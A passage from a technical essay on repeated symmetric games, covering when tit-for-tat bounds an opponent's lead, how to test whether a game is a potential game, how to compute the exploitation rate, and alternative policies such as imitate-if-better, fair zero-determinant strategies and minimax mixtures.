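|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat's probability of cooperating | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability if it repeated its own action | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Own payoff minus opponent's payoff | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 |

The third row is one fifth of the fourth. The constants are therefore 1/5, −1/5 and 0, so tit-for-tat enforces the relation s = s′.

Tit-for-tat treats the players equally, but Press and Dyson show that other strategies of this kind need not. A player who cooperates with probabilities 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3 after the four possible outcomes of the previous round holds the opponent's average payoff at exactly 2. Other probabilities secure the player a larger share of the gains from cooperation.

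The idea extends beyond the prisoner's dilemma. Ueda (2022), in *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies*, allows any number of actions and any quantity B that depends on what the players did in a round. The player assigns a number c to each of its own actions, and these numbers must not all be the same. Its policy is a zero-determinant strategy controlling B if, after every round,

(expected c of its next action) − (c of its last action) = B(last round's actions),

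and B is not zero for every combination of actions.

When we add this equation up over many rounds, the left-hand side cancels in the same way as the opponent's gains against tit-for-tat, leaving only the first and last values of c. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, uses this to prove that the expected total of B lies between −(max c − min c) and max c − min c, however many rounds there are. The expected average of B per round therefore shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

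Earlier proofs for games without discounting assumed that the frequency of each outcome converges, but an opponent can prevent this. In one of Ueda's examples, the opponent alternates between blocks of cooperation and blocks of defection, each three times as long as the one before. If the agent plays tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, both players' average payoffs keep swinging between about 1.5 and 2.5, but their totals never differ by more than 5 points.

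Tit-for-tat fits the general definition exactly when the game is a potential game. If the opponent last played x and the agent last played y, the agent plays x next, so the left-hand side of the definition is c(x) − c(y). In a potential game we can use the strengths f as the numbers c, which gives f(x) − f(y) = Δ(x, y). Tit-for-tat is therefore a zero-determinant strategy that controls relative payoff. The difference between the largest and smallest strength is also the largest one-round difference, so the 2026 result gives the same limit as Duersch and colleagues. It also shows that tit-for-tat can't get ahead by more than that amount.

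To prove the converse, Ueda notes that c(x) − c(y) changes sign when x and y are swapped. If this difference equals a linear combination of the two payoffs, that combination must change sign too. Only multiples of the payoff difference do so, except in games where the two payoffs always have the same sum, and there the other combinations reduce to such multiples. The payoff difference therefore has the form f(x) − f(y), so the game is a potential game.

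Changing the payoffs for one pair of actions can be enough to remove this control. In one three-action game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, high takes 1 point from middle, middle takes 1 from low, and high takes 2 from low. When tit-for-tat faces an opponent that cycles through low, middle and high, both players average 0. If high and low tie instead, tit-for-tat loses an average of 2/3 of a point per round to the same opponent. Ueda also proved that, outside potential games, for any linear relation between the players' average payoffs, there is an opponent looking only at the last round against which tit-for-tat can't enforce it, provided that play settles into a stable pattern. The case of opponents with longer memories remained open.

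Because the two players' long-run averages are equal in a potential game, an opponent can raise its own average against tit-for-tat only by raising the agent's by the same amount. In the Cournot example, the two firms together can earn at most 36 a round, so the opponent can't average more than 18. It reaches that average by producing 3 units every round, which also gives the tit-for-tat firm an average of 18.

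### Payoffs and cooperation under the guarantee

An opponent that cares only about being ahead may choose differently, and the theorem puts no floor under what the agent then earns. Duersch and colleagues give an extreme example:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 4, 4 | 1, 2 |
| **Play B** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player always earns more from A than from B, and both do best if both play A. But B is the stronger action, because a player who chooses B against A finishes 1 point ahead of the opponent. If the opponent always plays B, a tit-for-tat agent that opens with A is never more than 1 point behind. However, it earns 1 point in the first round and nothing afterwards, as it does in chicken against an opponent who always goes straight.

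Such an opponent also lowers its own payoff, finishing with 2 points in total when it could have had 4 in every round. An opponent that wanted points would play A, so how dangerous this is depends on why the opponent might prefer a lead to a high score.

The theorem also doesn't ensure cooperation, even between two agents that both follow tit-for-tat. Press and Dyson note that their scores are then indeterminate, because each player only repeats the other's last move. The scores depend on the first moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each per round if both open with cooperation and 1 each if both open with defection. If one opens with cooperation and the other with defection, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 each. The limit on the lead holds in all three cases. A designer who wants cooperation therefore has to choose the opening move for that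 purpose.

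## Checking whether an interaction is a potential game

Tit-for-tat limits the opponent's lead only in exact potential games, so a designer should check the stage game before relying on that limit. For a symmetric game with finitely many actions, the check needs only the payoff table and some arithmetic.

### The test

1. Calculate Δ(x, y) = π(x, y) − π(y, x) for every pair of actions.
2. Choose any action r as a reference point and set f(x) = Δ(x, r).
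3. Check whether Δ(x, y) = f(x) − f(y) for every pair.

The game is an exact potential game if and only if every pair passes, in which case f gives the strength of each action. The choice of reference point r doesn't affect the result, because in an exact potential game, changing r only shifts all the strengths by the same amount.

Duersch and colleagues give an example of a game that fails. The table shows Δ for the player choosing the row:

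| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **B** | −1 | 0 | −10 |
| **C** | 1 | 10 | 0 |

With A as the reference point, the strengths are 0 for A, −1 for B and 1 for C. C should therefore beat B by 2 points, but it beats B by 10, so the pair fails the check by 8 points. An opponent can gain −1 + 10 − 1 = 8 points on tit-for-tat every three rounds by repeatedly playing B, C and A in that order.

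Only one pair needed checking here. Pairs that include r pass automatically, and swapping x and y only changes the sign on both sides. With m actions, this leaves the pairs among the other m − 1 actions, which makes

(m − 1)(m − 2)/2

independent conditions. There are none for two actions, one for three, 36 for ten and 4,851 for a hundred.

Games without symmetry require more equations. *On Potential Equations of Finite Games* (2015) reports that a game with n players and k actions each requires at least (n − 1)kⁿ − nkⁿ⁻¹ + 1 equations. For two players this is (k − 1)², or 81 with ten actions each. Each equation can take a form due to Monderer and Shapley. In a two-player game, choosing two actions for each player gives four cells of the payoff table. The check goes around these cells by changing one player's action at a time and adds up the gains of the player who moves at each step. In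 a potential game the total is always zero.

Two players can run this kind of check when each knows only its own payoffs. *The Communication Complexity of Local Search* (2018) describes a randomised procedure that requires very little communication compared with the size of the payoff tables. It also shows that no procedure can check for ordinal potential games with so little communication. In those games, the potential only has to rise whenever a player gains by changing its action.

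### Why most larger games fail

The economic examples passed because the part of the payoffs that depended on the combination of actions was the same for both players. Every symmetric game that passes has this structure. Ueda splits each payoff into the average of the two players' payoffs, which they share, and half the difference between them, which in a potential game is ½f(x) − ½f(y). Sandholm's *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (2009) gives a similar condition for any number of players. He splits a game into components according to which players' choices matter, and shows that a potential exists exactly when those players have identical payoffs within each component.

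A game with three or more actions and payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being a potential game. *Decompositions of two player games* (2011) shows that the part of a symmetric game that prevents it from being a potential game is a combination of rock-paper-scissors games. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) likewise identifies cyclic dominance as the obstacle.

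The cycle can be hard to see in the rules of the game. Suppose two agents bid for an item worth 10 to each of them, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. A bid of 1 beats a bid of 0 by 10 − 1 = 9 points, and a bid of 2 beats a bid of 1 by 8. For the differences to add up, a bid of 2 would have to beat a bid of 0 by 17, but the difference is only 8. An opponent that repeatedly bids 1, 2 and 0 in that order therefore outscores tit-for-tat by 9 + 8 − 8 = 9 points every three rounds.

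The Cournot duopoly passes the check only because its demand curve is a straight line. If the firms produce quantities x and y at the same constant cost per unit, the difference between their profits is the margin per unit times (x − y). The margin depends on total output, x + y, so this difference can be written as f(x) − f(y) for all quantities only if the margin changes by the same amount with each additional unit.

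### How much a failure costs

A failed test shows that some opponent can increase its lead over tit-for-tat without limit, but not how quickly. We can find the rate by drawing a point for each action and an arrow from every action a to every action b, labelled Δ(b, a). The label is the amount the opponent gains on tit-for-tat by playing b after a, because tit-for-tat is then playing a. Repeating an action gains nothing. Any sequence of actions against tit-for-tat is a path along these arrows.

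A long path consists of cycles and at most m − 1 leftover steps. The opponent's best long-run gain per round, λ, is therefore the largest average of Δ around any cycle. After T rounds, the opponent's lead is at most λT plus m − 1 times the largest one-round difference. In a symmetric game, λ is zero exactly when the game has a potential.

The test gives a rough estimate of λ. If the largest mismatch is e, then λ lies between e/3 and e. The opponent can average e/3 by cycling through the two mismatched actions and r. It can't average more than e, because the strengths cancel around any cycle and leave only the mismatches. Choosing the strengths differently can reduce the largest mismatch to λ but no further, by linear programming duality. So λ also measures how far the table of differences is from one that passes the test.

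Richard Karp's algorithm calculates λ exactly without listing every cycle. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) gives the version for a maximum. Fix a starting action, and let Dₖ(v) be the most that the opponent can gain in exactly k steps that end at action v. Each value comes from the previous ones by trying every possible last step:

Dₖ₊₁(v) = max over u of [Dₖ(u) + Δ(v, u)].

After m steps,

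λ = max over v of min over k < m of [Dₘ(v) − Dₖ(v)] / (m − k).

For the game with actions A, B and C, starting from A, the values are:

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ending at A** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| **Ending at B** | – | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Ending at C** | – | 1 | 9 | 9 |

For A, the quotients are 8/3, 8/2 and 8/1, and the smallest is 8/3. For B and C, the smallest is 0. So λ = 8/3, which matches the average from the cycle B, C, A.

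The running time is proportional to the number of points times the number of arrows, which here is about m³ steps, or a million for a hundred actions. Finding the cycle itself takes more care. According to *Computable Ergodic Optimisation* (2026), Karp's original article gave an incorrect argument for this step, and no one noticed for four decades. A designer can check the cycle a program returns by adding up the values of Δ along it.

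*Approximating the minimum cycle mean* (2013) points out that this kind of problem is essentially the same as planning in a world without chance, where each action has a known reward and leads to a known next state. Against tit-for-tat, the state is the opponent's own last action. An opponent can therefore find the best cycle with standard planning methods.

### A duopoly with a price floor

Two firms choose whole-number quantities from 0 to 108. The price is 109 minus total output, and each unit costs 1 to make, so a firm producing x against y earns

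π(x, y) = (108 − x − y)x.

This is a Cournot duopoly with linear demand, so every pair passes. With r = 0, the strength of a quantity is f(x) = 108x − x². But if the firms together produce more than 109 units, this formula makes the price negative. Suppose the price instead stops at zero:

π(x, y) = (max(109 − x − y, 0) − 1)x.

The strengths measured against r = 0 stay the same, because one firm alone can't push the price below zero. They are 2,916 for a quantity of 54 and 0 for a quantity of 108. The test therefore requires a firm producing 108 to finish 2,916 behind a firm producing 54. But at a price of zero, each firm loses only its production cost, so the larger one finishes 54 behind and the pair fails the test by 2,862.

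The opponent can exploit this by producing 54, 108 and 0 in turn, against a tit-for-tat firm that starts at 0:

| Opponent | Tit-for-tat | Price | Opponent's profit | Tit-for-tat's profit | Δ | Δ without the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 0 | 55 | 2,916 | 0 | 2,916 | 2,916 |
| 108 | 54 | 0 | −108 | −54 | −54 | −2,916 |
| 0 | 108 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **2,808** | **−54** | **2,862** | **0** |

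In the first round, the opponent is the only seller. It then has to return the tit-for-tat firm to zero output without giving up the lead. Without the floor it can't, because flooding the market in the second round would lose it everything it gained in the first, but with the floor it loses only 54 points. In the third round, the tit-for-tat firm copies the opponent's quantity of 108 and sells it at cost, while the opponent produces nothing so that the cycle can start again.

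The opponent's lead grows by 954 a round on average, and no other cycle of these quantities gives a higher average. (If the firms could produce 109 units, the cycle 54, 109, 0 would raise the gain from 2,862 to 2,970 every three rounds.)

The opponent averages a profit of 936 a round from this cycle, but each firm would earn 1,458 if both produced 27 units. No opponent can average more than 1,458 against tit-for-tat in this game, so an opponent that wants profit has no reason to play the cycle. An opponent trying to outlast its competitor might still play it, because giving up 522 a round turns the tit-for-tat firm's profit of 1,458 into a loss of 18.

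Whether a game passes the test also depends on which actions are available. If neither firm can produce more than 54 units, the price never reaches zero and the game with the floor passes.

### Errors in estimated payoffs

A designer may have to estimate the payoffs. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, each Δ is off by at most 2ε. The average of Δ around any cycle is then also off by at most 2ε, and so is the estimated λ. The test combines three values of Δ for each pair, so estimation error alone can produce a mismatch of up to 6ε. A larger mismatch proves that the game is not a potential game.

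Estimates with some error can't prove that an interaction is a potential game. If the estimated λ is zero and ε is 0.05, tit-for-tat could still lose 0.1 points a round, or 100 points over 1,000 rounds. That rate may be acceptable in a short interaction, but the total loss no longer has the fixed limit that the theorem provides. To rely on that limit, the designer needs a reason to believe the payoffs have the required form, such as a rule that gives both players the same benefit. Errors in the size of a shared benefit do no harm, because they cancel when one payoff is subtracted from the other.

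A model that is accurate only for familiar behaviour is more dangerous. If the firms in the duopoly had never produced more than 100 units in total, a straight line would fit all the past prices perfectly, and the fitted game would pass the test. But in one round of the exploiting cycle they produce 162 units, and the model predicts a price of −53 instead of zero. An opponent can choose actions for which the model is wrong, so the designer should test the payoffs for every action the rules allow, including those nobody has tried.

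### Separating out the part that causes the loss

Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) showed in *Flows and Decompositions of Games* that every finite game splits uniquely into three parts:

- The nonstrategic part of a player's payoff depends only on what the others do, so it doesn't affect the player's choice.
- The potential part has a potential function.
- The harmonic part contains the cyclic conflict, as in rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies. Games with no potential part almost never have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

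If two players have h actions each, the harmonic part has (h − 1)² dimensions, one for each equation in the general test.

For a tit-for-tat player, only the harmonic part matters in the long run. The nonstrategic and potential parts affect who is ahead in a given round, but each contributes a difference of strengths to Δ, which cancels around every cycle.

Candogan and colleagues work out the split for a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the loser pays the winner 3 points when paper beats rock, 6 when scissors beat paper and 9 when rock beats scissors. The harmonic part is ordinary rock-paper-scissors with the average stake of 6. A payment of 6 changes the lead by 12, and an opponent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors does gain an average of 12 points a round on tit-for-tat.

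*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) applies the same mathematics to tables of results between AI agents. It splits a table into a transitive part and a cyclic part. The transitive part can be described by a single rating for each agent, like an Elo rating in chess, which comes from the agent's average result against all the others. Calculating the strengths of actions this way also helps when payoffs are noisy, because the strengths don't depend on measurements against a single reference action. In the game with actions A, B and C, the averages are 0, −11/3 and 11/3. Subtracting their differences from Δ leaves 8/3 for every pair, in the same direction around the cycle, which equals λ. With more than three actions, the largest leftover value is only an upper limit on λ.

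*Priority Coordination Games* (2026) uses a related split for networks of agents that each choose a priority level. It first removes the effects of each agent's choice alone, then splits the remaining interaction between two neighbours into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part.

### Near-potential games

Researchers have also studied whether a game that is almost a potential game behaves like one. In games generally, small changes in payoffs can have large effects. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, give an example where players take turns switching to actions that pay them more. Play settles down if one payoff is slightly above zero, but cycles forever if that payoff is slightly below zero.

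The distance δ between two games is the largest difference between what a player gains from a change of action in one game and what the player gains from the same change in the other. Standard software can find the closest potential game by solving a convex optimisation problem. In one two-action example, where the players have different payoffs, the gains around the four cells add up to 8, whereas in a potential game they would add up to zero. The closest potential game changes each of the four gains by 2, so the distance is 2.

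Candogan and colleagues prove that if players take turns switching to better actions, play ends up among combinations of actions where nobody can gain more than δh by switching. Here δ is the game's distance from the nearest potential game, and h is the number of possible combinations. The guarantee is weak in large games. With two players and ten actions each, h is 100, so a distance of 0.1 allows gains of up to 10. They also show that if a game is close enough to a potential game and has finitely many equilibria, the action frequencies under fictitious play end up near an equilibrium. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) extends results for other learning rules to near-potential games, and notes that the players don't need to know which potential game is closest.

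Being close to a potential game helps tit-for-tat too, but only by limiting how fast it loses. Apart from terms that depend on a single action, Δ(x, y) is the difference between two gains from changing actions, and each gain is within δ of its value in a potential game. So λ is at most 2δ. But unless the game is an exact potential game, some opponent's lead still grows without limit, however small δ is.

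In *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) turn the decomposition into a score between 0 and 1 by dividing the size of the potential part by the combined sizes of the potential and harmonic parts. The prisoner's dilemma scores 1 and matching pennies scores 0. They generated a million random games for each combination of player and action counts they studied, and found that the average score fell as either count increased. A standard no-regret learning algorithm rarely reached an equilibrium in games scoring below 0.4, but reached one in most games scoring above 0.6.

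This score predicts whether learning will converge, but it can be misleading about how much tit-for-tat could lose. Bichler and colleagues found that first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, score much higher than auctions in which the losers also pay, and that learning converged in first-price auctions. Yet the opponent bidding 1, 2 and 0 gains 9 points every three rounds against tit-for-tat in a first-price auction. They also found that second-price auctions, where the winner pays the other bid, have the same harmonic part as first-price auctions. The same three bids then earn differences of 10, 9 and −10, which also add up to 9. Multiplying every payoff by 1,000 would leave the score unchanged but make tit-for-tat's losses 1,000 times as large, so a designer who needs to know what tit-for-tat could lose should calculate λ.

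## Choosing a policy when the check fails

If the stage game is not a potential game, some opponent can use tit-for-tat as a money pump, but other policies may still limit the opponent's lead. Whether a policy does so depends mainly on which actions beat others. One action beats another if the player who chooses it finishes the round ahead. In some games, the designer can rank the actions so that no action beats one ranked above it. In others, such as rock-paper-scissors, the actions beat each other in a cycle, so no such ranking exists.

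### Copying only winning actions

An agent that follows imitate-if-better copies the opponent's last action only if that action earned more than its own, and otherwise repeats its own. Duersch and colleagues compare this rule with tit-for-tat in the A/B/C game, whose relative payoffs served as an example of a failed check. Its payoffs are:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
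| **Play A** | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | −1, 0 |
| **Play B** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |
| **Play C** | 0, −1 | 10, 0 | 0, 0 |

The opponent from that example repeats B, C and A. The next table shows how it does against both rules when each agent opens with A.

| Round | Opponent | Tit-for-tat | Opponent's gain | Imitate-if-better | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | −1 | A | −1 |
| 2 | C | B | 10 | A | 1 |
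| 3 | A | C | −1 | C | −1 |
| 4 | B | A | −1 | C | −10 |
| 5 | C | B | 10 | C | 0 |
| 6 | A | C | −1 | C | −1 |
| **Total** | | | **16** | | **−12** |

Against tit-for-tat, the opponent plays B in the first round, losing a point, so that the agent will copy B, and then takes 10 points. An imitate-if-better agent doesn't copy B, because B lost. Once it reaches C, it stays there, since no action beats C. It can fall 10 points behind if it opens with B, but no further, so it is essentially unbeatable in a game that has no potential.

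This protection fails in some games. In *Unbeatable Imitation*, Duersch and colleagues proved that in a finite symmetric game, imitate-if-better is a money pump if and only if the relative-payoff game (the stage game scored by Δ) contains a generalized rock-paper-scissors submatrix. Such a submatrix is the part of the relative-payoff table restricted to a set of actions, each of which loses to another action in the set.

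To prove one direction, suppose that such a set exists and the agent starts with one of its actions. The opponent plays an action from the set that beats the agent's, and the agent copies it. Another action in the set beats the copied one, so the opponent can win every round.

Conversely, if the opponent's lead grows without limit, the opponent must win infinitely many rounds. After each loss, the agent switches to the action that just beat its own, and it keeps that action until it loses again. The agent therefore moves through an endless sequence of actions, each of which beats the one before it. Because the game has finitely many actions, some action must appear twice. The actions from its first appearance up to its second each lose to the next one in the sequence, so they form a generalized rock-paper-scissors set.

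The same argument limits the opponent's lead when no such set exists. With m actions, the agent can switch at most m − 1 times without repeating one, so the lead never exceeds m − 1 times the largest one-round difference.

To look for such a set, a program can repeatedly delete an action that no remaining action beats. If it has to stop while actions remain, each of them loses to another remaining action, and the agent is exploitable from any of them. If it deletes everything, the order of deletion is a ranking and imitate-if-better is safe. In the A/B/C game the order is C, A, B. The procedure uses only the sign of each payoff difference, so an error in an estimated payoff does no harm unless it changes who wins or turns a win into a tie.

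Many games that fail the test for a potential pass this easier one:

- In the duopoly with a price floor, the firm whose quantity is closer to 54 always earns more, so the ranking starts at 54 and works outwards. Imitate-if-better never falls more than 2,916 points behind, whereas tit-for-tat can lose 954 points a round.
- In the auction for an item worth 10, where the higher bidder pays its own bid, a higher bid beats a lower one as long as it stays below 10. If the agent opens with a bid of 0, the opponent can raise its bid by 1 in each round and gain 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 points, five times the most that a bidder can gain in one round. After that the agent bids 9 and the opponent gains nothing more.
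- Duersch and colleagues describe a coordination game in which each player can also decline to take part, which gives both players nothing. One of the two active choices beats the other by 3 points. An opponent can win those 3 points from tit-for-tat, decline for a round so that the agent copies it, and return to the weaker choice at no cost. Imitate-if-better loses the 3 points only once.

The first move can matter too. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that beats the other three, an agent that opens with the fourth action never loses a round, but one that opens with rock can keep losing forever because the opponent can play only the original three actions and never show it the fourth.

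The rule sacrifices a lot of cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, as Ueda notes, imitate-if-better is the same as grim trigger. After the opponent defects once, the agent defects too and keeps defecting from then on. If the opponent goes back to cooperating, the agent earns 5 against the opponent's 0 and has no reason to copy it. If the opponent keeps defecting, the two tie and the agent repeats its own action. In general, an agent that follows this rule only moves up the ranking, so if cooperation isn't at the top, a single exploitative move ends it for good, even if the opponent made that move by mistake.

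### Strategies that equalise payoffs

A fair zero-determinant strategy forces the two players' long-run averages to be equal, as tit-for-tat does in potential games, and it can move down the ranking as well as up. In *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, Ueda (2022) identified which other games allow one. The agent needs two different actions, a strongest one with which it never earns less than the other player in a round, and a weakest one with which it never earns more. A fair strategy exists if the agent has both actions and the players don't always earn the same anyway. If either action is missing, no strategy meets the earlier definition of a zero-determinant strategy, although other policies may still equalise the averages.

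Ueda and Fujita (2025), in *Zero-determinant strategies in repeated continuously-relaxed games*, describe a simple construction by Alex McAvoy and Christoph Hauert that uses only these two actions. Let W be the largest one-round difference. The agent then follows three rules:

- If it played its strongest action and finished k points ahead, it switches to the weakest with probability k/W.
- If it played its weakest action and finished k points behind, it switches to the strongest with probability k/W.
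- Otherwise it repeats its last action.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this is tit-for-tat. Defection is the strongest action, cooperation is the weakest, and every difference is either 0 or 5, so the agent either switches for certain or stays.

The opponent's expected lead stays bounded because the agent's expected strength changes by the same amount as the lead. If the weakest action has strength 0 and the strongest has strength W, an agent that has just lost k points with its weakest action plays an action of expected strength k in the next round. An agent that has just won k points with its strongest action drops to an expected strength of W − k. Strength can never exceed W, so the opponent's expected lead can't either.

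In the game with actions low, middle and high, where the higher action always wins by 1 point, the agent switches between low and high after every round that isn't a tie. It never falls more than 1 point behind, while the limit for imitate-if-better is 2 points.

Ueda also proved that every game without a generalized rock-paper-scissors set has a fair zero-determinant strategy, except trivial games in which the players always tie. The two actions are the top and bottom of the ranking. No action beats the top one. The bottom one can't beat any of the others, because each of them was removed from the table when no remaining action, including the bottom one, could beat it.

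A fair strategy can exist even in a game where imitate-if-better is exploitable. Ueda's example is rock-paper-scissors with two extra actions that tie with everything. An imitate-if-better agent that opens with rock loses without limit, but the two extra actions meet the condition for a fair strategy.

The duopoly with a price floor shows what the agent gains by being able to come back down. Suppose the agent uses only the quantities 0, 27 and 54, with strengths of 0, 2,187 and 2,916 from the formula 108x − x². After each round it picks its next quantity, at random if necessary, so that

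expected strength of the next action = strength of the last action + opponent's profit − own profit.

The right-hand side always lies between 0 and 2,916 in this game, so the agent can always find suitable probabilities. It opens with 27, the quantity that gives both firms the highest profit if both choose it. Its play then depends on the opponent:

- If the opponent also produces 27, both earn 1,458 and the agent stays at 27.
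- If the opponent produces 54 instead, it gains 729 points, and the agent moves to 54.
- If the opponent then goes back to 27, it falls 729 points behind for that round, and the agent returns to 27 as well.
- If the opponent floods the market with 108 units while the agent produces 54, the agent finishes 54 points ahead. It then produces 27 with probability 2/27 and otherwise stays at 54.

In the last case, tit-for-tat would copy the 108 units and give up all 2,916 points of strength in return for the opponent's loss of 54. The fair strategy concedes 54 points on average. Since its opening quantity is only 729 points weaker than the strongest one, the opponent's expected lead never exceeds 729. Imitate-if-better has the same limit when it opens with 27 units. But once it moves to 54 it never returns, and at 54 units each the price only covers the cost.

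Unlike tit-for-tat, a strategy of this kind requires knowing the exact payoffs. The agent also can't make it work in an unsuitable game by linking that game to a suitable one. *Properties of zero-determinant strategies in multichannel games* (2025) considers two players who play several symmetric games in parallel and add up their payoffs. A fair strategy for the total exists only if each game has one of its own.

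### A game in which every action loses to another

The harder case is a game without a strongest action. The C/D/E game below adds a third action, E, to a prisoner's dilemma. E does well against defectors and badly against everyone else.

| | Other plays C | Other plays D | Other plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate (C)** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 0 |
| **Defect (D)** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 4 |
| **Exploit defectors (E)** | 0, 3 | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |

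Mutual cooperation gives the players 6 points between them, more than any other outcome. But D beats C by 5, E beats D by 4, and C beats E by 3, so the three actions form a generalized rock-paper-scissors set. Here is an opponent that plays D, E and C in turn against a tit-for-tat agent that opens with cooperation:

| Opponent | Tit-for-tat | Opponent's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
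| D | C | 5 | 0 |
| E | D | 4 | 0 |
| C | E | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **12** | **0** |

The opponent gains 4 points a round for as long as the game lasts. It wins every round, so an agent using imitate-if-better copies every move and does no better. In the duopoly, pumping tit-for-tat reduced the opponent's own profit. Here the opponent averages 4 points, more than the 3 it would get from cooperating, so even an opponent that cares only about its own payoff has a reason to pump the agent.

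The agent has to randomise to limit the opponent's lead in this game. For each action the agent can play, some action beats it by at least 3 points. If the agent's policy has no randomness, an opponent that knows the policy can work out each move in advance and win every round.

Suppose it plays C, D and E with probabilities c, d and e. The opponent's expected gain per round is then:

- 3e − 5d if it plays C
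- 5c − 4e if it plays D
- 4d − 3c if it plays E

All three are zero when c, d and e are in the ratio 4 : 3 : 5, which gives probabilities of 1/3, 1/4 and 5/12. Against this mixture, the opponent can't expect to gain or lose ground, whatever it does.

Every finite symmetric game has a mixture against which the opponent can't expect to gain. This follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem, according to which each player of a finite zero-sum game has a mixture that guarantees the value of the game. The relative-payoff game is zero-sum and treats both players alike, so its value must be zero. There is therefore a mixture p with

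Δ(x, p) ≤ 0 for every action x,

where Δ(x, p) is the opponent's expected lead from a round in which it plays x. A linear program with one constraint for each action finds it. In rock-paper-scissors the mixture plays each action a third of the time, which Ueda lists among the known unbeatable strategies. If the game has a strongest action, playing it every time is such a mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means always defecting.

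These mixtures are closely related to the fair strategies. Ueda and Fujita call a fixed mixture a "one-point" zero-determinant strategy if it enforces a payoff relation without ever responding to the opponent. They assume that each player can observe the other's probabilities, as when each "player" is a population, but an agent that never responds has no need to observe anything. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, give a general test for strategies of any memory length. An agent can hold the expected value of a quantity φ at zero if and only if

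min over p of max over x of φ(p, x) ≤ 0 ≤ max over p of min over x of φ(p, x),

where p is the agent's mixture and x is the opponent's action. If φ is the relative payoff in a symmetric game, the minimax theorem makes both outer values zero, so the test always succeeds. Some strategy therefore equalises the players' expected payoffs in every finite symmetric game, provided that the agent may use mixtures as building blocks and remember which one it used last.

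Two limits make this less useful. Dimou and McAvoy show that in some games an agent can enforce equality however long the game lasts, while in others it can do so only if the game never ends. The prisoner's dilemma is of the second kind, so tit-for-tat can finish behind by one round's payoff difference if the game stops. In the C/D/E game, the agent can enforce equality at any length, but only because it can play the mixture in every round. No other mixture guarantees that the agent isn't behind in expectation, and no other mixture guarantees that it isn't ahead, so their construction has no second mixture to switch to.

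The mixture thus protects the agent but doesn't reward anyone for cooperating. Two agents that play it against each other earn about 1.65 points each per round, a little over half of what they could have earned.

### Cooperating within a budget

The agent can combine cooperation with the mixture by tracking the opponent's lead. It cooperates until that lead exceeds a set limit b, then plays the mixture forever. This resembles grim trigger, except that the agent punishes with a mixture against which the opponent can't expect to extend its lead.

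The opponent's expected lead stays bounded in any finite symmetric game. While the agent cooperates, the lead is at most b at the start of each round. The round that breaks the budget can add no more than g, the most that any action gains against cooperation. From then on, whatever has happened so far, the expected change in each round is zero or negative. So for any opponent and after any number of rounds,

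expected lead ≤ b + g.

In the C/D/E game, g is 5. With a budget of zero, the first successful defection triggers the mixture, and the opponent's expected lead never exceeds 5 points, the same limit as for tit-for-tat in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. With a budget of 10, the opponent can defect twice and return to cooperating without consequences, so a designer should count the whole budget as lost.

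The next table compares the policies in four games. Each entry is the largest lead an opponent can expect to build if the agent starts with the least favourable action its policy allows.

| Policy | Prisoner's dilemma | Low, middle, high | A/B/C game | C/D/E game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 5 | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Imitate-if-better | 5 | 2 | 10 | No limit |
| Fair strategy with two actions | 5 | 1 | 10 | Doesn't exist |
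| Minimax mixture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget policy with b = 0 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 5 |

A bounded lead would be of limited use if the opponent still preferred to defect. After the budget runs out in the C/D/E game, its expected payoff per round is:

| Opponent plays | Calculation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3 × 1/3 + 0 × 1/4 + 3 × 5/12 | 2.25 |
| D | 5 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/4 + 0 × 5/12 | 1.92 |
| E | 0 × 1/3 + 4 × 1/4 + 0 × 5/12 | 1 |

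The most it can get is 2.25, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. With a budget of zero, a defection earns 2 extra points at once and then costs at least 0.75 points in every later round. It pays only if no more than two rounds follow. If each round leads to another with probability δ, cooperation is the opponent's best choice when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 2.25δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ is at least 8/11, or about 0.73.

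The opponent can't profit in the long run in other games either, as long as steady mutual cooperation earns the players more in total than anything else they could do. If each earns R a round by cooperating, their joint total over T rounds is at most 2RT. The opponent's own total is half the joint total plus half its lead, so

opponent's expected total ≤ RT + (b + g)/2.

The last term doesn't grow with T, so the opponent's long-run average can't exceed R. This holds for any policy that bounds the lead. But the limit doesn't guarantee that defecting leaves the opponent worse off, so the designer should still compare R with the best reply to the mixture, as in the table above.

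### What the budget policy costs

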